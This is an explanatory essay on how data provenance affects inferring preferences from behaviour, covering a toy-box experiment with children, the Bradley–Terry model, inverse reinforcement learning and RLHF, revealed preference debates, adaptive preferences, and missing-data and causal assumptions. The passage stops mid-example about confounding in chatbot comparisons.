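# What data provenance means for inferring human preferences from behavioural data

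## How are preferences inferred from behaviour, and where does provenance come in?

Preference inference means using people's behaviour to work out what they want. Economists use purchases for this, recommendation services use clicks and viewing time, and companies that train AI systems pay people to mark the better of two answers. These records are indirect evidence of preferences, because they also depend on what the person knew, their limited attention, the options they faced, and which part of the event a person or machine recorded. The *data-generating process* is everything that led from the person's preferences to the recorded data. *Provenance* is what an analyst knows about that process for a given record.

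The same record can support different conclusions depending on the process that produced it. An experiment showed that even preschool children reason as if they understood this.

### The toy box

Kushnir, Xu and Wellman (2010), in *Young Children Use Statistical Sampling to Infer the Preferences of Other People*, showed three- and four-year-olds a puppet named Squirrel and a box of toys. Squirrel looked into the box and took out five red discs. Every child saw this, but the contents of the box varied. It held only red discs for one group, equal numbers of red discs and blue plastic flowers for another, and 18% red discs and 82% flowers for the third. The experimenter then laid out a red disc, a blue flower and a yellow cylinder, and asked the child to give Squirrel the one he liked. Each child did this twice, with different toys the second time.

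*The Child as Econometrician* (Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) reports that the children picked the disc (or its counterpart in the second round) an average of 0.96 times in two tries with the all-red box, 1.29 times with the half-red box and 1.67 times with the 18%-red box. A child choosing at random among three toys would average 0.67, and the 0.96 was not reliably different from that.

The box should matter because it determines how likely Squirrel is to draw five red discs if he picks at random. From the all-red box, he is certain to. From the half-red box, the probability is 0.5 to the fifth power, about 0.03, or one in 32. From the 18% box, it is 0.18 to the fifth power, about 0.0002, or one in 5,300. Chance is enough to explain five red discs from the all-red box, but a liking for red discs explains five from the 18% box much better than chance does.

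The puppet, Squirrel, was equally consistent with every box, and Kushnir and colleagues found that children did not infer a preference from consistency, time spent with the toys or positive attention to them. The researchers also ran a version with toddlers, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Preschoolers Use Statistics to Understand Others*. An adult took five toys of one kind from a box and played with them happily, whether that kind made up 18% or 82% of the box. The toddlers concluded that she had a preference only when the toys were scarce. Ma and Xu got a similar result with 16-month-olds, who watched an actor choose a boring object six times. The infants later offered the actor a boring toy over an exciting one in 44% of cases when more numerous exciting toys had been available, compared with 9% when the boring toy had been the only option.

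### From choices to a reward function

Lucas and colleagues used a model from economics to check whether the children's answers matched what an ideal reasoner would conclude. Economists had long used the model to estimate what buyers want in cars, telephone services and refrigerators. It needs a few definitions, which apply equally well beyond studies of children.

To prefer one thing to another is to rank it higher. A *reward function* (economists say "utility") represents this ranking by assigning each outcome a number, with larger numbers for preferred outcomes. This works if the person can compare any two options and the ranking contains no cycles. But people will take tea on Monday and coffee on Tuesday with nothing else changed. To allow for this variation, we need a *choice model*, which is an assumption about how likely each choice is, given the reward function and the circumstances.

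Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive the most common choice model as follows. At the moment of choosing, each option's reward gets a random boost or cut, and the person takes whichever total is largest. If the random amounts are independent and all follow one particular bell-like curve, the standard Gumbel distribution, then the probability of choosing an option is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its reward. For a choice between two items, A and B, this is the *Bradley–Terry model*:

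P(A over B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two items. If A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, the formula gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73. Rewards of 12 and 11 also give 0.73, because only the difference matters. That difference equals the log odds of choosing A, so an analyst can also estimate it from observed choices. If someone picks A over B in 73 cases out of 100, the reward difference under the model is about 1.

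Inferring a reward function from a longer series of choices takes two more ideas. The *likelihood* of a reward function is the probability it gives to the choices the person made. If the choices are independent, this is the product of their separate probabilities. *Bayes' rule* then gives the probability of each candidate reward function in light of those choices, which is its probability beforehand multiplied by its likelihood, rescaled so that the probabilities of all the candidates add up to one.

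Suppose a child considers just two possibilities and thinks them equally plausible: either Squirrel is indifferent, or a red disc has a reward 3 higher than a blue flower. With the 18% box, a Squirrel who likes discs takes one with probability 0.18e³ / (0.18e³ + 0.82), which is about 0.82, and takes five in a row with probability 0.36. An indifferent Squirrel does so with probability 0.0002. The five discs are therefore some 1,900 times more likely if he likes them. The same calculation for each box gives:

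| Red discs in the box | Probability of five discs if Squirrel is indifferent | Probability of five discs if he likes them | Resulting belief that he likes them | Children's picks, out of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.96 |
| 50% | 0.03 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 1.29 |
| 18% | 0.0002 | 0.36 | 0.9995 | 1.67 |

When the box held only red discs, Squirrel had to take red ones whatever he liked. His taking them is therefore no evidence of his preference, and the belief about it does not change.

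The actual model allows for every strength of liking or dislike, not just two. An earlier paper by Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, *A rational model of preference learning and choice prediction by children*, reports a correlation of 0.93 between the model's predictions and the children's choices, with a single adjustable setting that made little difference. That is a good fit, though to only a handful of proportions. The paper also gives the size of the box as 38 toys, so the simple arithmetic above is slightly off, because each disc Squirrel removes makes the next one rarer. If seven of the 38 toys were red, an indifferent puppet would draw five discs with a probability of about 0.00004, not 0.0002, which strengthens the argument. Later experiments by Jern and colleagues, cited in *A Rational Framework for Group-Based Selective Social Learning*, support the same approach for adults in more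 complex settings.

The one mismatch was that children who saw the all-red box still leaned a little towards the disc, though the model gives no reason for them to. Lucas and colleagues suggest that Squirrel could have left the box alone, so he preferred every disc he took to some alternative that nobody could see. Adding one unseen option to each choice raised the correlation to 0.95. But they thought of this explanation after seeing the mismatch, which may itself be due to chance. As a better test, they propose making it clear that Squirrel has to take something, which should remove the lean if they are right.

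In another experiment, by Hu and colleagues, 31 preschoolers watched a puppet choose toy A over toy C five times out of five, and toy B over toy C seven times out of ten. Although the puppet had picked B more often than A, 86% of the children judged that it preferred A. They were right under the model's assumptions, because the more strongly someone prefers a thing, the more consistently they choose it when it is available. Someone who had only a list of the chosen toys, without the options offered each time, would count seven picks for B and five for A and rank the toys the other way round.

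### Inverse reinforcement learning and RLHF

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is one of the two main machine learning methods for inferring preferences from behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function and a program finds, by trial and error, behaviour that scores well. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and looks for the reward function. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem for optimal behaviour, meaning that the person or animal observed pursues its own goals as well as it can. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it for observed behaviour in general. In a common version, the analyst computes how somebody pursuing a candidate reward function would tend to act in each situation, then adjusts the function to make the observed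 actions as probable as possible. Suppose a commuter drives past the ramp to a faster toll motorway every morning and takes the back road. A reward function based only on travel time makes this very improbable, while one that also includes the toll makes it likely. But if the ramp was closed all month, the commuter's route doesn't show whether the toll mattered.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on a reward function fitted to people's judgements of its outputs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes how developers do this with language models. They begin with a model that can already follow instructions. Human raters compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. From these choices the developers fit a reward model, usually a language model altered to give each answer a single score. The Bradley–Terry formula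 converts the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that a rater would prefer one to the other. If the preferred answer scores 2 and the other scores 1, the probability of the rater's choice is 0.73. Training adjusts the reward model to raise these probabilities across the whole dataset. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more common, usually with a penalty for straying too far from the original model. RLHF is now one of several training stages. Others use example answers, or tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the result, but developers still rely on RLHF for qualities of style and tone that are hard to write down as a rule.

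Zeng and colleagues show that inverse reinforcement learning treats each observed action as chosen over everything else the person could have done, while RLHF treats each preferred answer as chosen over one other answer. If only two actions are possible, the two reward-learning problems are the same. Both methods therefore depend on knowing the *choice set*, the options a person could choose from or was aware of. Learning from demonstrations requires the analyst to assume complete knowledge of the available actions, which Zeng and colleagues count as a limitation. In RLHF the pair of answers is usually recorded, but Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often just better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong.

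### The process and the knowledge of it

An observer can lack the provenance of data even when the process that generated it is unchanged. For example, a child might arrive late, see five red discs on the table and never see the box they came from. If she thinks the three boxes are equally probable, she has to average over them. The five discs then have a probability of about 0.71 if Squirrel likes red discs and 0.34 if he is indifferent, so her belief that he likes them rises from 0.5 to only 0.68. Had she seen the box, she would have been practically certain that he likes red discs if it was the 18% box, and would have learned nothing about his preference if it was the all-red box.

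In this example, whether Squirrel likes red discs doesn't depend on what the child who arrived late knows, so provenance affects only how well the evidence supports the conclusion. This may not be true of every human preference. Some economists define preferences by choices (the doctrine of revealed preference), and on that view it is less obvious that the circumstances of a choice are not part of the preference.

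Several parts of the process can alter the conclusion:

- **Who chose.** Diesendruck, Salzer and colleagues, in *When Choices Are Not Personal*, repeated the three-box design with either one or two people choosing. Children took a lone chooser's picks as a sign of that person's taste only, and the number of choosers affected how far they generalised.
- **From what.** This is the choice set, including options that the analyst cannot see, such as Squirrel's option of taking nothing.
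- **Knowing and noticing what.** Squirrel looked into the box before he chose. Had he worn a blindfold, five discs from the 18% box would have been a remarkable accident and no sign of what he liked.
- **In what setting.** Lambert notes that the visual display of options influences people's preferences, and that users may think a reasoning model less intelligent if it answers too fast.
- **Who recorded it, and how.** Some early RLHF projects had raters use an eight-point scale, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. The developers then reduced each judgement to a bare win or loss before training the reward model, so a narrow preference and an overwhelming one left the same mark.

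## Does provenance change what an inferred preference means, or only how well it is supported?

The answer depends on what a preference is, and economists and philosophers disagree about that. Behaviourists hold that preferences are patterns in what people choose, while mentalists hold that they are mental states that help cause choices. Other writers focus more on where a preference came from than on what it is, and give less weight to one that grew out of deprivation or manipulation.

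Suppose Ruth and Karim each bought one bag of rice a week last year, so their purchase records are identical. Ruth's shop sells rice and pasta at the same price. Karim's shop sells only rice, and he can't get to another shop. Does Karim prefer rice to pasta?

### Preferences as patterns of choice

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson set out to remove utility from economics, because most of his colleagues thought nobody could measure it. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, traces what became of the programme. Samuelson worked from purchases and required only that they be consistent. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she must not buy the other at prices where she could still afford the first. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker showed that a stronger consistency condition yields everything preference theory had implied about demand.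 In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite list of purchases. Economists now fit such functions to choices from some sets of options and use them to predict choices from others.

Even Samuelson's condition requires some provenance. To work out what else a shopper could have afforded, an economist needs the prices and the shopper's budget as well as the list of purchases.

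Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, describes behaviourists as holding that to prefer A to B is roughly to choose A when facing both, or to be someone who would. If only actual choices count, Karim has no preference between rice and pasta, because he has never chosen between them. His choice set is then part of what his preference is, so provenance affects meaning as well as support. If hypothetical choices count too, there may be a fact about what he would buy from a fuller shelf, but his record doesn't cover it. Economists who want to predict behaviour in new situations need to count hypothetical choices.

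Thoma defines preferences by choices because people choose in so many ways. They act on habit, impulse or a sense of duty, or after long deliberation. Researchers have also applied the theory of consistent choice to rats and pigeons. The theory covers all of these cases without taking a position on what goes on inside the chooser.

The usual objection is that choices also depend on beliefs. Beck repeats Thoma's example of Sam, who eats a full spoon of wasabi thinking that it is avocado cream. An analyst who concluded that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful would predict his later food choices badly. *In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma, 2020) accepts that the analyst must describe the options as the chooser understood them, so Sam chose avocado cream, but still treats a preference as a choice between options described in this way. Thoma also requires the description to include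 any feature that would change the person's choice if they believed it was present or absent.

Beck thinks an analyst can't meet this requirement without using information about motives. A feature changes someone's choice because the person cares about it, so choosing which features to include depends on knowing what the person cares about. This seems a little hasty, because an analyst can discover that a feature matters by varying it and watching what people do, without knowing why it matters. But Beck could fairly reply that the two camps would then be collecting the same information under different names.

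### Preferences as mental states

Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, separate two claims that are often combined under the name of revealed preference. The first is that economists should use only choices as evidence, and the second is that a preference is nothing more than the choices. An economist can accept the first and reject the second. Archaeologists, for example, have little evidence other than pots and ruins, yet their theories are about how people lived. Dietrich and List regard preferences as real states that economists know through their effects. They also see no good reason to limit the evidence to choices when economists can use what people say.

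The main example is Amartya Sen's polite dinner guest. Offered a large, a medium and a small apple, the guest takes the medium one. Offered only the medium and the small, he takes the small one. No ranking of the apples by themselves can produce both choices, because they put the medium and small apples in opposite orders. At home he would take the biggest. The natural explanation is that he likes large apples but thinks it rude to take the largest on the plate. But he might instead want his host's approval, or have elaborate preferences about apples in company.

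All of these explanations fit what he did at dinner. Dietrich and List argue that there can still be a fact about which is correct, because the explanations predict different honest answers if someone asks him, and perhaps different behaviour elsewhere. For example, we would expect a guest who wants approval to take the large apple once the host leaves the room, but not a guest who follows the rule for its own sake. An analyst who knows that the guest chose at someone else's table will at least consider manners, while one who has only a list of apples taken will think the guest is inconsistent or prefers small apples.

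Mentalists also object that behaviourism makes preferences useless as explanations. If preferring the vegetarian dish just is choosing it, then "she chose it because she preferred it" means she chose it because she chose it. In *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, Vredenburgh (2020) answers that the objection assumes the wrong account of explanation. On a unificationist account, a theory explains by bringing many separate facts under a few patterns, and it need not name a cause.

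The philosopher Daniel Hausman describes the mental state more exactly: to prefer A to B is to judge A better after taking into account everything one considers relevant. Karim may have made such a judgement about rice and pasta, or he may never have thought about it. His purchases, like Squirrel's discs from the all-red box, are no evidence either way, though they suggest that he prefers having rice to going without. Ruth's purchases are evidence of how she compares rice with pasta, provided that she noticed the pasta.

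So far the two camps draw the same conclusions about Ruth and Karim. Beck presents a case meant to show where the camps disagree, using Thoma's example of a woman who normally drinks coffee because she likes the taste, but drinks tea before an important meeting to calm her nerves. Suppose an analyst observes her only on days without meetings. A utility function that always ranks coffee above tea fits every observation. Beck says the function adequately summarises what she did but is wrong as a claim about the mechanism behind her choices, because that mechanism responds to meetings.

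But a behaviourist who counts hypothetical choices can also call it wrong, because the woman would choose tea before a meeting. The two camps therefore differ less than either suggests. *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* goes further and denies any sharp distinction between them. Dietrich and List's mentalism draws on functionalism, the view that something is a mental state because of the role it plays. The paper argues that functionalist claims reduce to claims about which inputs lead to which outputs, which is what behaviourists were describing.

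### Where a preference came from

Now suppose Karim's shop begins to stock pasta at the same price as rice. He tries it, goes back to rice, and says he likes rice better. Behaviourists and mentalists can agree that he prefers rice. Does it matter that he spent years without an alternative?

Getting used to rice hardly matters, but people also get used to poor health, low wages and a lack of schooling. The philosopher Jon Elster wrote about *adaptive preferences*, which people form by coming to want only what they can have, like the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. This process relieves frustration and happens without the person's knowledge, and Elster contrasted it with deliberately training oneself to want less. Martha Nussbaum took up the problem in her work on women in poor communities. She described malnourished women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh, India, who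 had no reliable clean water and apparently felt no anger about it until a government programme showed them that things could be different. A planner who relied on their earlier wishes would have given water a low priority.

Manipulation raises a similar problem. A rival firm might spread a false rumour that pasta makes people ill, or spend years advertising rice to Karim until he wants nothing else. (Recommendation systems that change their users' tastes may do this on a larger scale.)

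In these cases, provenance can affect a preference's authority, meaning how much weight someone acting for Karim should give it, without changing the analyst's conclusion about what Karim prefers or how well supported that conclusion is. Concern about origins is therefore compatible with either account of what a preference is.

Circumstances shape every preference, so their influence alone is not a reason to discount one. Most people like the food they grew up with, for example, and nobody proposes to discount that. Elster suggested checking whether a preference reverses when the options change back. Someone moves from the country to the city and comes to prefer the city. If she returns and soon prefers the country again, her preference depends on where she lives. If she still prefers the city after living in both, she has probably learned something about it. This test is useful, but it requires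 choices from before and after the options changed, which a year of purchases from one shop does not include.

Critics worry that talk of adaptive preferences lets officials justify overriding people's choices. Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, shows how easily appeals to a person's better-informed self go wrong. A person who had all publicly available information might have no further wish to read and learn, but we can't infer from this whether she should read now, when she is still ignorant. Thoma thinks that anyone who wants to set aside a person's own choices should carry a heavy burden of proof.

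She does allow for correcting mistakes about means. Her example is a vegetarian with a sweet tooth who passes over the mince pies because she doesn't know they contain no meat. Disregarding that choice respects the vegetarian's ends. Adaptive preferences are harder because the ends themselves may have adapted, without any mistake about how to reach them. If the women in Nussbaum's example already wanted good health, telling them about dirty water only corrects a belief about means. If they had stopped hoping for it, a planner acting on their behalf has to rely on a wish they don't yet have.

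Robert Sugden, an economist whose work Thoma discusses, avoids the problem by ranking choice sets instead of outcomes. He proposes that people are better off whenever they can choose everything they could before and something more. So the shop should stock pasta, and Karim can buy what he likes. Nobody has to decide whether his taste for rice is really his own. But the proposal ranks two choice sets only when one contains the other, so a shop with room for only one of the two foods can't use it to decide which to stock.

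### Setting suspect choices aside

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to respect people's choices without first deciding what lies behind them. They record each choice with its choice set and its *ancillary condition*, a feature of the situation that may affect behaviour but that a planner does not count when judging outcomes. Examples are the order of items on a shelf and the time of the decision. They say, roughly, that a person unambiguously chooses A over B if the person never chooses B when A is available, whatever the ancillary condition.

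Suppose a cafeteria customer picks chocolate when chocolate is at eye level, picks a banana when bananas are, and never picks liquorice. She unambiguously chooses both chocolate and bananas over liquorice, but her choices between chocolate and bananas conflict, so Bernheim and Rangel do not rank those two. They show that under weak assumptions, rankings built from unambiguous choices never form a cycle, so they can be used to compare policies even when they are incomplete.

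The analyst has some choice over whether to treat a detail as an ancillary condition or as part of the option's description. If every detail of the occasion went into the description, no option would appear twice, and past choices would offer no guidance. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking what would change if a planner made the decision for the person. A red car is still red whoever picks it, so colour belongs to the car. The customer's own moment of decision disappears when somebody else decides, so it counts as a condition of choice. Thoma's requirement for describing options gives a different result. If the customer notices the position of the bananas and responds to it, "banana at eye level" becomes a separate option. That description may be better for predicting what she will take, but it is of little help to someone packing her lunch.

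A ranking with many gaps may be too weak to use. Leaving out some choices can fill some of the gaps, and Bernheim and Rangel propose leaving out those where the person misperceived the choice set through inattention, faulty memory or a wrong forecast. They imagine someone who chooses one option when he hears both described, and the other when part of the description is in writing. If it turns out that he had to read in a dark room, the choice he made after hearing both descriptions is the better guide. In their other example, an American visitor to Britain looks left and steps into the road as traffic comes from the right. They would infer his preferences from what he does when he is attending to the traffic, since his mistake doesn't show that he wanted to be run over.

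It is often harder than in these examples to see which choice to drop. Suppose someone decides on Sunday to have fruit on Friday, then takes chocolate when Friday comes. One analyst trusts Sunday's choice because temptation was further away, while another trusts Friday's because only then could the person properly appreciate the chocolate. Bernheim and Rangel write that "choice patterns alone cannot resolve that controversy." Having the person choose on Saturday which decision should stand doesn't help either, because that is one more choice made at a distance from the chocolate, and someone would have to justify giving it priority.

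Bernheim and Rangel supplement choices with neuroscience and other evidence, such as a test of what the person knew or the person's admission that they misunderstood. In earlier work on addiction, they argued that repeated drug use disrupts the brain's forecasts of value when cues associated with the drug are present, so choices made away from those cues deserve more weight. Thoma reports two conditions that Bernheim later gave for calling a choice a mistake. The person's understanding of the options must conflict with the information available to them, and they must have chosen differently than they would have without that error. Thoma defends the approach but grants that such evidence is hard to get without talking to the person. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann have proved a related limit for machines that infer reward functions from behaviour.

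Some critics doubt that there is always a mistake to find. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise economists who treat odd choices as errors and try to reconstruct people's true preferences. In Thoma's account of Sugden's argument, shelf position affects choice by drawing attention to some features of a snack over others. The same psychology explains choosing the banana and choosing the chocolate, so neither choice is the distorted one. The customer may have no settled way of trading taste against health. This is a strong objection to methods that always produce a complete ranking, but a weaker one to Bernheim and Rangel's approach, which leaves such cases open.

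Karim's case poses a different problem for their rule. Rice and pasta were never on the shelf together, so he never chose either one when the other was available. A program that applied the rule mechanically would therefore put rice above pasta and also pasta above rice. Bernheim and Rangel exclude this by assuming that every finite set of options appears among the relevant choice situations under at least one condition, but one year in Karim's shop is far from meeting that assumption.

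For people whose choices are nearly all suspect, such as patients with dementia, they suggest using the choices of similar people whose decisions are sound. By analogy, Ruth's choices could stand in for Karim's, but this assumes the two have the same tastes, and their identical records are not evidence that they do.

### What lies behind a preference

Owain Evans's 2015 thesis, *Bayesian computational models for inferring preferences*, distinguishes actual from informed preferences and basic from derived ones, which helps to sort these cases. In the usual sense, an actual preference is one that a person has now, and an informed preference is one they would have if they knew the relevant facts. Sam actually wanted what was on the spoon, but he would have left it there if he had known the relevant facts.

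A basic preference is for something wanted for its own sake, while a derived preference is for something wanted as a means to something else. Ruth may buy rice because she likes it, or because she believes it keeps her children full for longer. Her receipts are the same either way, but learning that pasta is just as filling gives her a reason to reconsider only if she buys rice to keep her children full. Evans points out that false beliefs and inefficient plans make preferences harder to infer, as does the mere possibility of them.

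The distinctions help more with deception than with deprivation. If Karim avoids pasta because of the rumour that it causes illness, his preference is derived from a false belief, and telling him the truth may remove it without overriding him. But a taste he acquired over years without alternatives may by now be basic and survive any amount of information, so anyone who wants to discount it needs an argument about its origin.

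People also have to work out their own preferences. Some AI alignment researchers propose that people do this by treating felt reward, such as pleasure or disgust, as evidence about their values and not as the values themselves. In their example, a diner enjoys escamoles, which she has not tried before, until someone tells her that they are ant larvae. She feels disgusted and begins to think less of the dish. Then she reflects that her automatic aversion to putting insects in her mouth would have produced the disgust anyway, and she partly restores her opinion.

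Statisticians call this *explaining away*. Suppose the diner sees two possible causes of disgust: she does not value the dish, or her aversion to insects has fired. The causes are independent, each has a probability of 0.3, and either is enough by itself. The probability of disgust is then 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.51. When she feels disgust, she should raise the probability that she doesn't value the dish from 0.3 to 0.3 / 0.51, about 0.59. If she then becomes certain that the aversion fired, the probability falls back to 0.3, because the aversion would have caused disgust whether or not she valued the dish, just as the all-red box could only produce red discs.

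This describes how people reason about their values, but, as its proponents accept, it doesn't establish that there are fixed values for them to discover. Someone who stops enjoying singing during an illness can blame the illness, or can conclude that she values singing only when she is well. Her feelings are the same either way, so she can't use them to decide which description is right. Bernheim and Rangel's analyst has much the same problem in deciding whether a circumstance is part of the option or only a condition of the choice. In other cases the person may have had no view until somebody asked.

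### Where the disagreement changes an inference

All sides agree that Karim's year of rice gives no reason to conclude that he would choose it over pasta. Once behaviourists account for Sam's mistake, all sides also agree that the analyst needs to know what the chooser believed was on offer. An economist who only wants to predict sales in shops like Ruth's can ignore the remaining disagreement, but it matters when circumstances change or when somebody wants to act on Karim's behalf.

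| What happened | If preferences are patterns of choice | If preferences are mental states | If origins affect authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dinner guest takes the medium apple | He prefers a medium apple when a larger one is on the plate | He may like large apples best and also care about manners | The same, unless somebody bullied him into his manners |
| Karim's shop adds pasta and he keeps buying rice | He prefers rice | He probably prefers rice, unless he hasn't noticed the pasta | He may prefer rice, but years without a choice could reduce its weight |
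| Karim avoids pasta because of a false rumour | He prefers rice to pasta that he believes harmful | He may like pasta and hold a false belief about it | His avoidance deserves little weight until he hears the truth |

The practical difference is clearest in the case of the rumour. While the rumour lasts, a shopkeeper can forecast Karim's purchases equally well from any of the three descriptions. Once it ends, a shopkeeper has reason to expect a change only if they recorded Karim's belief as well as "prefers rice to pasta". A public health official must also decide whether to correct the rumour or treat Karim's avoidance of pasta as his own business, and even an accurate forecast of his shopping won't settle that.

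## When can the way the data came about be ignored?

Analysts want to know when they can ignore how their data came about, because a full account takes a lot of work to compile and is often unavailable.

Suppose a company sends 100 customers two answers to the same question, one detailed and one brief, and asks which is better. Forty customers choose the detailed answer, ten choose the brief one, and fifty don't reply. If customers were equally likely to reply whichever answer they preferred, the best estimate is that 80% of customers prefer the detailed answer. But perhaps people who prefer the detailed answer reply 80% of the time, and people who prefer the brief one reply only 20% of the time. The same replies would then be expected if 50 customers preferred each answer, so the best estimate is 50%.

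The company cannot tell from the replies which account is right, because both predict exactly 40, 10 and 50. A survey of a million customers would estimate the same proportions more precisely, but it would not help the company choose between the two accounts.

### Rubin's result

*Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976) gives two conditions under which an analyst can leave the selection process out of likelihood-based inference, including Bayesian inference. First, the data must be *missing at random*, meaning that, given the observed values, the probability of the gaps does not depend on the missing values. Second, the parameters of the selection process must be *distinct* from those of the data. Statisticians call a selection process *ignorable* when modelling it would not change the inference.

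The proof is short. In a simplified version of the notation that Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?*, use, it needs these symbols:

- y_obs stands for the judgements in the record, and y_mis for the ones missing from it.
- m is the pattern of gaps, a list showing which judgements the record contains.
- θ is what the analyst wants to know, such as a reward function or the share of customers who prefer the detailed answer.
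- φ describes the selection process, such as the rate at which people reply.
- f_θ(y_obs, y_mis) is the probability of the full set of judgements, given θ.
- g_φ(m | y_obs, y_mis) is the probability of that pattern of gaps, given the full set of judgements and φ.

The likelihood of θ and φ together is a sum over every value the missing judgements could have had:

L(θ, φ) = Σ f_θ(y_obs, y_mis) × g_φ(m | y_obs, y_mis)

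If the data are missing at random, g has the same value in every term of the sum, so it can move outside:

L(θ, φ) = g_φ(m | y_obs) × Σ f_θ(y_obs, y_mis) = g_φ(m | y_obs) × f_θ(y_obs)

The first factor does not contain θ, so it multiplies the likelihood of every candidate reward function by the same amount and doesn't affect how they compare. With coin-toss replies, for example, g is 0.5 to the power of 100 and f is θ⁴⁰(1 − θ)¹⁰, which is largest when θ is 0.8. In the other version of the survey, each missing reply contributes the probability that a customer does not answer, which is 0.2θ + 0.8(1 − θ). Because this contains θ, the analyst can't move it outside the sum, and leaving it out changes the estimate from 50% to 80%.

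Distinctness means that any value of θ could occur with any value of φ. A Bayesian analysis also requires θ and φ to be independent in the prior. They would not be independent if topics with lopsided opinion were known to draw more replies. Ignoring the reply rate would then discard evidence about opinion.

Missing at random is a weaker condition than its name suggests, because the gaps can depend heavily on the values in the record. By contrast, *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* illustrates the stricter condition, *missing completely at random*, with a weighing scale whose batteries run out, leaving gaps that have nothing to do with anyone's weight. For an example of data that are only missing at random, suppose 100 raters judge a first pair of answers, and 60 of them pick the detailed one. The company sends a second pair to all 60 and to a random 8 of the other 40. The detailed answer wins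 with 45 of the 60 and with 2 of the 8. Whether a rater's second judgement is missing depends only on the first judgement, which is in the record, so the process is ignorable.

Even so, the company can't just average the second judgements. That would give 47 out of 68, or 69%, because raters who like detail are over-represented. A model of both judgements estimates 75% for the 60 raters and 25% for the 40, which comes to 55% overall. By Rubin's result, the analyst can leave out the rule for sending second pairs, but not the first judgements it depended on.

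Whether a process is ignorable also depends on the kind of inference. Likelihood and Bayesian methods use only the observed data, so the condition has to hold only for the gaps that occurred. Bias and confidence intervals concern what would happen if the data were collected repeatedly, so they generally require the condition to hold for gaps that could have occurred too. Seaman and colleagues describe a dispute that came from confusing these two versions of the condition, in which each side was right under its own definition. The statistician Daniel Heitjan imagined a study in which the values being measured affected whether people answered, but everybody happened to answer. He called the data missing at random because nothing was missing. Peter Diggle disagreed because another round of the same study could have had gaps that depended on the missing values.

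Seaman and colleagues also point out that ignorability, in Rubin's sense, is a property of the model an analyst assumes. An analyst can assume that whether each customer replies is as random as a coin toss, prove that the process is ignorable under that assumption, and still be wrong about why customers reply.

The result covers only how judgements got into the record, which is one part of the data-generating process. The mix of toys in Squirrel's box still belongs in f, and an analyst who leaves it out has the wrong choice model even if no choice is missing.

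### Comparisons as a causal question

Developers fit reward models largely to predict judgements that nobody has made, such as what a new user would think of two new answers. *Causal Inference* (Ding and Li, 2017) explains why such questions are also missing-data problems. In a drug trial, each patient has two *potential outcomes*, one with the drug and one without. Researchers can observe only one of them, and the rule for assigning the drug determines which. Assignment is ignorable, or *unconfounded*, if it doesn't depend on the potential outcomes among patients with the same recorded characteristics. Assigning the drug by coin toss guarantees this. Without randomisation, researchers can't confirm it from the data, because they would need the missing outcomes to check.

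*Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) applies this framework to preference learning. The prompt is the context, the pair of answers is the treatment, and the rater's preference is the outcome. Researchers who take this approach have set out the conditions a comparison dataset must meet for a reward model fitted to it to generalise reliably.

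*Consistency* requires the recorded judgement to be the one the person would make if given that prompt and that pair. It fails if raters see different versions of the same pair, for instance because a table displays properly in one app but as a jumble of symbols in another, and the record doesn't distinguish them. Ding and Li's version of the assumption also excludes interference between units. The order of the work can violate this, because a rater who has just read a very bad pair of answers may be kinder to the next pair.

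*Unconfoundedness* requires that, among cases that look alike in the record, what a person judges is unrelated to how they would judge it. *Positivity* requires that every combination of person, prompt and answers that the analyst wants to draw conclusions about had some chance of appearing in the data.

Analysts rely on these assumptions when they rank language models. Public leaderboards such as LM Arena show people answers from two models and ask which is better. Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, developed a way to rank models without assuming that the Bradley–Terry model is right. They do assume positivity, and that judgements are missing at random given the prompt:

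P(Y = 1 | X = x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x, S = 1)

Here X is the prompt, Y = 1 means the first model's answer wins, and S = 1 means someone recorded a judgement. The equation requires the people who vote on a given prompt to have the same preferences, on average, as the people who would have voted but didn't. If they do, the method gives valid confidence intervals even when it uses a biased automatic judge to help fill in missing judgements. If annoyed users tend to close the window without voting, the intervals can be narrow but centred on the wrong value.

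A choice model can make up for a failure of positivity, but only by adding an assumption. Suppose nobody has compared models A and C, but A beats B in 73% of comparisons and B beats C in 73%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each result implies a reward difference of about 1, so the difference between A and C is about 2, and the model predicts that A will beat C about 88% of the time. If preferences run in a cycle, with people preferring C to A, this prediction is wrong, and no comparison in the data would show the mistake.

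### Users who write their own prompts

Even when a leaderboard randomly chooses which models answer a prompt, users choose what to ask. They write prompts about their own work and interests, such as tax law, and what they know about a subject also affects how they judge an answer. This is *confounding*, where a hidden factor affects both which items a person judges and how the person judges them.

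Suppose that 10% of a chatbot's users are experts, and they write 90% of its technical prompts. Each expert therefore writes 81 times as many technical prompts as each of the other users, on average. Experts prefer the detailed answer to a technical question 80% of the time, and other users prefer it 30% of the time. The share of comparisons that the detailed answer wins is then:

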